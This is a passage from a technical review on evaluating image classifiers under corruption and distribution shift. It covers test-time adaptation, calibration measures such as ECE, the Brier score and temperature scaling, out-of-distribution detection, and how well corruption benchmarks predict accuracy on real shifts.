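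Later researchers have tried to improve on fixed resets. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, repeat the same conditions many times, which makes a slow loss of accuracy easy to see, and adjust the adaptation when the model starts to drift. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, note that accuracy drops after each full reset and takes time to recover. Their program averages the network's outputs over each batch and checks whether a few classes dominate more than usual. If so, it resets only the layers nearest the output, and it resets more of them when the dominance is further above its usual level. On CCC-Hard, this measure of dominance had an absolute correlation of 0.88 with accuracy, so it could also alert users who have no labels that accuracy is falling. It would give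 false alarms if the images arrived sorted by class.

Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% improvement over the previous best method on CCC-Hard. This must be a relative gain, because accuracies on CCC-Hard are so low. If the previous best were RDumb's 9.6%, for example, the new accuracy would be about 13.8%.

### Comparisons with equal tuning and time

Adaptation methods have their own settings, and a user with no labels cannot check which settings work best. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* found that results depend crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It recommends choosing both on the four extra corruptions and using the same values for every other dataset.

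The ranking of test-time adaptation methods can depend on how their settings are chosen. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) chose learning rates on a long version of ImageNet-C and applied them to other datasets. This helped two older methods, but CoTTA did better with its default rate. When labels were used to choose the best rate for each dataset, some older methods could outperform the paper's new one. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) also found that rankings can change when settings are chosen without labels.

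*Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) tunes every method the same way, searching the settings suggested by the method's inventors and using the labels to pick the best. The results are therefore upper limits, but the comparison is fair. On ImageNetV2, the unadapted model scored 62.97% and all eight methods scored between 62.8% and 63.3%. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 42.1% with Tent, 42.6% with SAR and 48.8% with SHOT, a method from 2020. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, however, SHOT lowered the score from 55.4% to 13.9% even with the best settings.

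Computing time can also change the ranking. On one graphics processor, Niu and colleagues needed 110 seconds to process 50,000 pictures with Tent and 115 with SAR. MEMO, which adapts to altered copies of each picture and then resets, took 15.5 hours. DDA, which tries to remove the damage with an image generator, took almost 41 hours. Sorting, mixing and small batches don't affect MEMO or DDA, because both treat each picture separately, but they are too slow for most cameras. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) supplied pictures at a constant speed, so that slower methods could adapt on fewer of them, and SHOT then beat SAR.

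*Tempora* (2026) compares nine methods under time limits. Each method runs on the same ResNet-50 and graphics processor with its default settings and batches of 64, and is reset between corruptions. The unadapted network takes about 39 milliseconds per batch, which is the baseline for the time each method adds. The results come from one random seed, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

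### What to report

A score for an adapted model means little without four details:

- **Batch size.** Include the weight given to the stored averages, if the method mixes them with new ones.
- **Order of the pictures.** State whether the program shuffled them within each corruption, the order of the corruptions, and the number of pictures of each. In a continual test, the order is a source of luck like the training seed. CoTTA's ImageNet-C error had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over ten orders, and *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) averages its controlled tests over ten random orders for this reason.
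- **Resets.** Say whether the model returns to its original state after each batch, at each change of corruption, at fixed intervals or never, and whether it classifies each picture before or after adapting to it.
- **Choice of settings.** Name the data used to choose them. Settings picked with test labels give an upper limit. Methods that request labels during the test, such as the one in *WISE-ATTA*, need a separate table.

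The same table should include the unadapted model, to show whether adaptation did any harm, and the model with new averages only, to show how much the more complicated method adds. For a continual test, accuracy over the last part of the run is also worth reporting, because the average over the whole run can look acceptable even if the model collapsed partway through.

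## Testing confidence as well as accuracy

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Accuracy scores don't measure it, but it largely determines how much harm errors on corrupted images do.

Suppose two classifiers each get 60 of 100 foggy pictures right. The first is 95% confident in every answer. The second is 95% confident in 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 25% confident in the other 50, of which 12 are right. If a person checks every picture with a confidence below 90%, all 40 of the first classifier's errors go unchecked. With the second classifier, the person checks 50 pictures and only two errors are missed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes low-confidence images to a physician.

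The right threshold depends on costs. If a check costs $c$, a mistake costs $e$ and the classifier is right with probability $p$, a check is worthwhile when $(1-p)\,e>c$, or

$$p<1-\frac{c}{e}$$

If a mistake is ten times as bad as having to check a prediction, it is worth checking any prediction with confidence below 90%. This rule works only if predictions made with 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten.

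### Calibration error and the Brier score

A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $n$ test pictures into bins $B_1,\dots,B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of pictures in each bin:

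$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i)-\text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

The table shows an invented classifier on 1,000 clean pictures and on corrupted copies of them.

| Confidence bin | Clean pictures | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Corrupted pictures | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 60% | 100 | 50 | 46 | 300 | 50 | 30 |
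| 60–90% | 200 | 75 | 77 | 300 | 75 | 50 |
| Above 90% | 700 | 98 | 97 | 400 | 95 | 80 |

On the clean pictures, the ECE is $0.1\times4+0.2\times2+0.7\times1=1.5$ points, so the classifier is well calibrated. On the corrupted ones, the ECE is $0.3\times20+0.3\times25+0.4\times15=19.5$ points, and the classifier is badly overconfident. Its average confidence falls from 88.6% to 75.5%, but its accuracy falls much further, from 87.9% to 56%.

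A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. One that gives every CIFAR-10 class a probability of 10% for every picture is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. The Brier score avoids this problem. For one picture with correct class $y$, it is

$$\sum_{c}\left(p_c-\mathbb{1}[c=y]\right)^2$$

where $p_c$ is the probability given to class $c$, and $\mathbb{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score for a test set is the average over its pictures, and lower is better. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog scores 0.32 if the picture shows a cat and 0.72 if it shows a dog. A completely certain answer scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong, and the classifier that always gives 10% scores 0.9. On average, no set of probabilities scores better than the true ones. But the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, so it can't show which of the two has got worse, and it makes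 sense to report the ECE as well.

ECE values from different papers may not be comparable, because they depend on the bins. Minderer and colleagues note that chance differences within small bins inflate the estimate, most of all when accuracy is near 50%. With 100 images in a bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 4 points at 50% accuracy and 1.7 points at 95%. Corruption usually moves accuracy towards 50%, so some of the apparent rise in ECE can come from this chance error rather than from worse calibration. Using fewer bins reduces the error, but overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide bin can cancel out. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration.

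### Temperature scaling and its limits

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier, and that a very simple correction worked well on most datasets. A network computes a score $z_c$ for each class before turning the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, $T$:

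$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

With scores of 4 for cat and 2 for dog, the network is 88% confident in "cat" at $T=1$ and 73% confident at $T=2$. Changing $T$ never changes the prediction, so accuracy stays the same. The user chooses the $T$ that makes the correct labels of some held-out photographs most probable.

Those photographs are normally clean, which is the weakness of the method. A single $T$ fitted to clean photographs corrects the overconfidence found there, and corruption then adds more. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how much this matters. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and tested both on 16 types of corruption at five severities. (Their 16 include Gaussian blur, which is not among the standard 15.) They compared an uncorrected network with six alternatives:

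- **Temperature scaling**, fitted on clean held-out data.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions over 128 such versions.
- **Stochastic variational inference (SVI)**, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, and also averages over samples.
- **Last-layer dropout** and **last-layer SVI**, cheaper versions that randomise only the end of the network.
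- **Ensembles**, which average the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting points.

The table gives the ECE in percentage points. Each of the 80 combinations of corruption and severity has its own ECE, and a quarter of these values lie above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
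|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| SVI | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Last-layer SVI | 5.8 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling reduces calibration error on the CIFAR-10 corruptions, but the error is still 18 points or more on a quarter of them. On another of Ovadia and colleagues' tasks, predicting clicks on advertisements, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction once the data had shifted.

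The ensemble has no advantage on the mildest CIFAR-10 corruptions, but it is clearly the best on the strong ones. It also has the best median Brier score on both datasets (0.299 on CIFAR-10, against 0.425 for the uncorrected network). ECE alone is not enough, because dropout cuts the median ECE on ImageNet from 10.2 to 4.3 points, yet its median Brier score is slightly worse than the uncorrected network's (0.754 against 0.733). The paper's printed formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, but these values are too large for that, so they must be sums like the one above.

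Ensembles probably help because networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on easy pictures and disagree on hard ones. Suppose three of five networks give "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and the other two give the reverse. The average probability of "cat" is then only 58%. Size alone doesn't explain the benefit, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks in the ensemble, but five networks gave most of the gain that Ovadia and colleagues saw with up to 50.

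### Newer and larger models

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 ImageNet models from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't slide filters over the picture as a ResNet does, were the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as the ImageNet-C corruptions became more severe. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean pictures but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones.

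Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues later found that the best-calibrated models on clean ImageNet were also among the best on shifted images. The results are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of correcting a given network, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. A low ECE on clean data is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration on shifted data if it comes from a correction fitted after training.

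Calibration may also matter less than accuracy when choosing between two models. Minderer and colleagues compared a large ResNet with a smaller one whose ECE was 0.9 points lower but whose error rate was 8 points higher. When the user could reject uncertain pictures for a fixed penalty, the more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every rejection rate up to 70%.

The latest pretrained models can be underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three older and three newer models and found that the newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on clean ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6 and 2.1 points, respectively.

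The ECE of the newer models fell as corruption became more severe because two faults partly cancelled out. The models started with too little confidence, and their accuracy then fell faster than their confidence, which closed the gap. The lower ECE is therefore not evidence of robustness. Temperature scaling corrects the initial underconfidence and so removes the cancellation. At severities 4 and 5, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points above the uncorrected value. Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on skin photographs, using much less data, and calibration error again rose with classification error for every design they tested. They conclude that the ImageNet result comes from how the models were trained rather than from their architecture, but they did not separate the possible causes.

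In a broader study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a new region. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and a check on model size suggested that the pretraining, rather than the size, was the reason. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their members, especially when each member was temperature-scaled separately before averaging.

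For single models, the best correction was to fit the temperature on clean images plus about a tenth as many unrelated texture images. Adding these presumably makes the classifier less confident about everything, which would also explain why it often worsened calibration on unshifted images. For ensembles, adding them often did harm. With the texture images added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a newer method that had led on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. A lead on the corrupted sets therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration under other shifts.

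Results from 2026 suggest that the problem remains. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained models on satellite images with simulated cloud, training only a small classifier on top of each. At severity 3, temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE of the models made for satellite images (40.0 points before, 40.3 after) and slightly raised that of the general-purpose models, from 24.1 to 25.1. *TrustMix* (2026) proposes a correction that also needs only clean data. At severity 5 of the corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet sets, it had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE with every network tested. Other methods sometimes had better negative log-likelihood, which, like the Brier score, also reflects accuracy.

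An adapted model needs its own calibration test, because methods such as Tent make predictions more confident whether or not they are right.

### Pictures of no known class

A CIFAR-10 classifier has to choose one of its ten classes even if the picture shows an apple. Detecting such pictures, usually called out-of-distribution detection, is a separate test of confidence. Krizhevsky noted in 2009 that CIFAR-100 could supply negative examples for CIFAR-10. Some of these are harsh tests, since a detector is expected to reject CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, which many people would call trucks.

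Researchers usually train a network on CIFAR-10 and then test it on a mix of CIFAR-10 test photographs and pictures from another set, such as CIFAR-100 or the house numbers in SVHN. The detector gives each picture a score, which in the simplest case is the network's confidence. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random CIFAR-10 picture scores higher than a random picture from the other set. Suppose three CIFAR-10 pictures have confidences of 99%, 90% and 60%, and two SVHN pictures have 95% and 50%. The CIFAR-10 picture has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

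The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. It also doesn't require a threshold, but a working system does, so papers often add the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95). Unlike the AUROC, the FPR@95 depends on which pictures count as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats the known pictures as positive, so its FPR@95 is the share of unknown pictures the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats the unknown pictures as positive, so by the usual definition its FPR@95 is the share of known pictures the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.

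OpenOOD is a shared program and set of tests for comparing detectors. For CIFAR-10, version 1.5 has two groups of unknown pictures. The near group, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, shows objects. CIFAR-100 is especially demanding because it comes from the same web collection as CIFAR-10, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different style of photograph. The far group has handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, and they provide separate unknown classes for tuning. These are some of their AUROCs, averaged within each group:

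| Detector | CIFAR-10, near (%) | CIFAR-10, far (%) | ImageNet, near (%) | ImageNet, far (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence alone | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 88.1 | 91.0 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| KNN (distance to the nearest training pictures) | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (discards most of a late layer's output) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| LogitNorm (changed training objective) | 92.3 | 96.7 | 74.6 | 91.5 |
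| Outlier exposure (trains on other unknown classes) | 94.8 | 96.0 | – | – |

No method does best on every test. ASH is more than ten points better than plain confidence on ImageNet's far group but more than ten points worse on both CIFAR-10 groups. A good CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work with larger images and more classes. Outlier exposure does very well on CIFAR-10, but it needs a suitable set of extra images, and Zhang and colleagues could not find one for ImageNet that avoided the test classes. Training with AugMix raised ASH's score on ImageNet's near group from 78.2% to 82.2%.

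Averages over several unknown sets hide large differences between them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists an older detector, MDS, with an AUROC of 83.6% against CIFAR-100 and 91.2% against SVHN. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a detector that beat plain confidence on every unknown set in its CIFAR tests except CIFAR-10 pictures shown to a CIFAR-100 network.

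Large pretrained models can separate even CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 without fine-tuning. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that larger versions of DINOv3 do this better. The paper first shrinks all the images to the lowest resolution in the comparison, since a detector could otherwise tell the datasets apart by sharpness. These models have probably seen CIFAR-100 classes such as apples and pickup trucks in training, so "unknown" here means only "outside CIFAR-10's ten classes".

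### Rejecting damaged pictures of known classes

A detector that rejects unfamiliar pictures may also reject a blurred picture of a dog. Zhang and colleagues count this as a mistake, since the picture still shows a dog and "dog" is one of the classes. Their test, which they call full-spectrum detection, also counts pictures from ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R as known. All the current methods they tested did much worse on it than on the standard test.

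In other uses, the system should notice damage and reject the damaged object, even though the object still belongs to its class. The 2022 version of OpenOOD includes a factory inspection test in which detectors train only on pictures of flawless products and then have to find defects such as scratches.

Most classifiers fall between these cases, and the rule from the start of this section suggests how to judge them. A wildlife camera that rejects half of its slightly blurred pictures of deer wastes data if the classifier would have labelled 95% of the rejected pictures correctly. If strong noise cuts accuracy to 40% and a person can look at the rejected pictures, the classifier should reject most pictures. A single AUROC can't distinguish the two situations. For each corruption and severity, it is more informative to report the share of pictures rejected at the chosen threshold, the accuracy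 on those accepted, and the accuracy the classifier would have had on those rejected.

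## Whether corruption scores predict accuracy on real photographs and in use

The evidence suggests that classifiers with better scores on simulated corruptions also make fewer mistakes on photographs with similar real damage, although the improvement is smaller on the real photographs. Corruption scores are a poor guide to accuracy after other changes, such as a move to a new country or hospital.

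### Separating robustness from accuracy

The largest early study of this question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most conditions were synthetic, such as corruptions and adversarial attacks. The natural ones used unmodified pictures: ImageNetV2, stills from two video collections, ObjectNet (household objects in varied poses and lighting) and ImageNet-A, described below.

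A model can do better on shifted pictures simply because it is a better classifier. Suppose model A falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but the shift costs it 14 points and costs A only five. Effective robustness therefore compares a model $f$ with what its clean accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)$$

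Here $\beta$ is a trend fitted to 78 standard models, which had only ordinary ImageNet training. Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ before fitting a straight line, for the same reason Recht and colleagues used the probit scale.

Among their most accurate models, even the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was small. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra pictures, has a clean accuracy of 88.3%. The trend predicts a drop of 8.6 points, to 79.7%. The real drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

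A method with positive effective robustness may still not be useful, because it may lower accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test sets. On a video test that counts a model's worst answer among neighbouring frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and they want a method's effective and relative robustness both to be positive.

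### Gains that did not carry over

The table shows some of their results. Corrupted accuracy here is an average over 38 corruption settings, so it differs slightly from the ImageNet-C score.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| With AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| With DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
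| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| Trained on four of the test corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 |
| With extra training on Instagram pictures | 81.2 | 54.0 | 1.35 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised corrupted accuracy by almost 17 points and effective robustness by 0.7 points. Because clean accuracy fell slightly, ImageNetV2 accuracy rose by only about a third of a point. DeepAugment alone looks better, but ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, and differences this small are weak evidence.

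Across the models with extra data or a robustness method, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with effective robustness on ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues concluded that the usual corruption average predicts robustness to natural shifts weakly at best.

The video stills are a partial exception, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52, possibly because video often has motion blur and compression damage. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on one of the two sets by 6.3 points, but that set has only 2,530 pictures and its classes match ImageNet's poorly. The benefit did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

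Some individual corruptions predict better than the average does. Effective robustness to the brightness corruption correlated at 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. However, training on a corruption that predicts well does not necessarily help. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened pictures had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, close to its baseline's −0.36.

ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so its results need separate treatment. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 2.2% on it, one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix 3.9%, and a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures 45.4%. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of ordinary ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Because the pictures were chosen for ResNet-50's errors, a low score for a ResNet-50 variant is weak evidence of how it would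 do on other hard photographs.

### Paintings, blurry photographs and shopfronts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputed the conclusion that gains on synthetic corruptions don't transfer. It introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. DeepAugment and AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the model's error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain.

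A rendition is not a damaged photograph, however. For a buyer worried about cameras, the more relevant test is their set of 1,000 real blurry photographs, which they found by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". They ran the same networks on these and on the four simulated blurs of ImageNet-C:

| Network | Clean error (%) | Simulated blur error (%) | Real blur error (%) |
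|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With pretraining on 21,000 classes | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |
| With AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| With adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

The two blur tests put the paper's ten networks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. The network with both augmentations does best on real blur, although its clean error is slightly higher than the plain ResNet-50's.

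AugMix and DeepAugment together remove 20 points of error on simulated blur and seven on real blur, so about a third of the gain carries over. About 40% of the gain carries over with AugMix alone and 45% with DeepAugment alone. The larger network and the extra pretraining reduce error less on simulated blur, but nearly two thirds of their gain carries over to real blur. The augmentations' gains may shrink more because augmented pictures resemble simulated blur more than real blur, as Mintun and colleagues found for AugMix's overlaid copies.

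With 1,000 photographs, small differences in the last column can't be distinguished from chance. If one network is right and the other wrong on 200 of them, the 95% interval around the difference in accuracy is about ±2.8 points. The seven-point gain is well outside that range, but the differences among AugMix, DeepAugment and the larger network are too small to rank them.

Results on other real changes were much less encouraging. The same researchers trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in North America, then tested them on pictures that differed in one respect at a time. Pictures from an older camera raised a ResNet-50's error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, but pictures from France raised it to 56.7%. AugMix reduced the error on the French pictures to 55.4%, while DeepAugment increased it to 59.1%. In a test on clothing photographs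 with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden, no method did much better than its accuracy on the unshifted test would suggest.

### Where the two studies agree

The two groups agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their tests and confirmed the gain. A ResNet-50 with both augmentations had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on that dataset. They found no gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, and the other group's results from France are consistent with that.

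Researchers disagree about how much to infer from corruption scores. *The Many Faces of Robustness* goes too far in calling its results "a resounding validation" of synthetic tests, since the only real corruption it tested was blur, on just 1,000 photographs. Taori and colleagues had no test set of photographs with real corruptions, so the low correlations they found don't show that a synthetic fog score is useless for predicting accuracy in real fog. Methods for improving corruption robustness seem to help when a shift changes textures and fine detail, but they do little when it changes what is in the picture, such as the style of shopfronts in France.

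### When clean accuracy is enough

A corruption test would be unnecessary if clean accuracy perfectly predicted accuracy on corrupted images. *Accuracy on the Line* tested how well it does, using more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations. It measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy under distribution shift that a straight line explains on the probit scale.

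In CIFAR-10-C, $R^2$ was 0.99 for fog, 0.94 for brightness, and at least 0.94 for snow, frost, defocus blur and the elastic transform. It was only 0.44 for Gaussian noise, and several other corruptions had no linear trend. For an ordinarily trained network, a fog score therefore adds little information to the clean score, while a noise score adds a lot. Networks with special training need both scores, since adversarially trained networks collapsed in fog.

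The paper offers a simple theory of the difference. Suppose there are two classes, and a picture is a signal $\mu$ (for one class) or $-\mu$ (for the other) plus random variation of size $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ have length one is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. If a shift multiplies the signal by $\alpha$ and the variation by $\gamma$, then

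$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

The relation between accuracy before and after the shift does not depend on the classifier's weights, so every classifier lies on one line. If the shift halves the signal, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 84%, and one with 84% falls to 69%. The line also roughly holds if the signal moves in a random direction, provided each picture consists of many numbers.

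Clean accuracy is a poorer predictor of accuracy under Gaussian noise because, as in Yin and colleagues' account, the noise disturbs fine detail far more than broad patterns. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can differ in how much they rely on fine detail, and so lose very different amounts of accuracy. In a test of this explanation, replacing the usual noise with noise that had the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 photographs raised $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93. The theory does not explain why the trends are tighter on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

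Outside the standard test sets, the trend is sometimes strong and sometimes missing. It was strong for satellite pictures taken in years after the training pictures ($R^2=0.98$, using accuracy in the worst region). For animals photographed by wildlife cameras at new locations, $R^2$ was 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those trained from scratch. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse on shifted data. A buyer who doesn't know how noisy the training data was therefore can't assume the trend holds.

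### Models trained on web pictures

Large and varied training sets were the main exception in Taori and colleagues' results, but the number of images alone did not explain their effect. Several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million other pictures had −0.23 points. Cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

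The gains can be much larger on other shifts. Training on Instagram images lowered a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram includes many drawings and paintings, which ImageNet's collectors excluded, so ImageNet-R may hardly be a shift for this model. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to avoid the same problem.

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned web pictures and can classify images without training on ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, the two versions tested were well above the trend on all the natural ImageNet shifts, with a clean accuracy of only about 60%. On CIFAR-10.2 they were only slightly above it. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) extends this work to OpenCLIP and similar models, but it divides average shifted accuracy by clean accuracy instead of measuring the distance from a trend, so its numbers don't measure effective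 robustness. For models A and B above, the ratios would be 0.94 and 0.84.

Further training can remove the advantage. ImageNet networks used without fine-tuning lost less accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 than the trend predicted. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 made them more accurate on both sets, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 was then only about what the trend predicted. *Accuracy on the Line* also cites a parallel study in which models lost effective robustness as fine-tuning went on. A company that adapts a web-trained model to its own pictures should therefore repeat the robustness tests afterwards rather than rely on the original model's scores.

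### Driving, medicine and farming

Several groups have made corrupted test sets for object detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) cites such work on winter driving, 3D detection for autonomous vehicles and aerial photographs. Simulated weather is especially weak on roads because a program that adds rain to a dry scene leaves out the wet reflections, spray and headlights that come with real rain. A good score on simulated weather is useful, but it can't replace testing on footage of real bad weather.

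Medical images provide evidence of both kinds, but from different models. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied six simulated corruptions to small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They estimated how often a network stays right under random versions of each corruption, a measure close to, but not the same as, corrupted accuracy. A ResNet-18 with 90.7% accuracy on clean images scored 66.0% under defocus blur and 40.2% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored about the same under motion blur (40.7%).

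Both networks coped relatively well with simulated changes in tissue stain, but real differences between hospitals can be far more harmful. In *Accuracy on the Line*, networks trained to find breast cancer in tissue samples from three hospitals were tested on samples from another, which stains and scans its slides differently. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 95% down to about 50%, the level of guessing. Averaging ten training runs of each design did not reduce the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably but did not remove it. The tasks and networks differ, so this doesn't refute the simulated result, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on a simulated stain test instead of testing on its own slides.

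*The Many Faces of Robustness* mentions that classifiers for diabetic eye disease tuned in the laboratory did worse when used in clinics in Thailand.

*From Code to Field* (de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) applied the 19 simulated corruptions to 4,000 photographs of mango leaves, with seven classes of diseased leaf and one of healthy leaves, but did not compare the results with field photographs. It tested five networks and divided each one's errors by those of ResNet-101 instead of AlexNet, so its mCE values are not comparable with others. LCNN, a small network designed for mango leaves, had the lowest mCE at 48.9, ahead of VGG-16 at 63.4.

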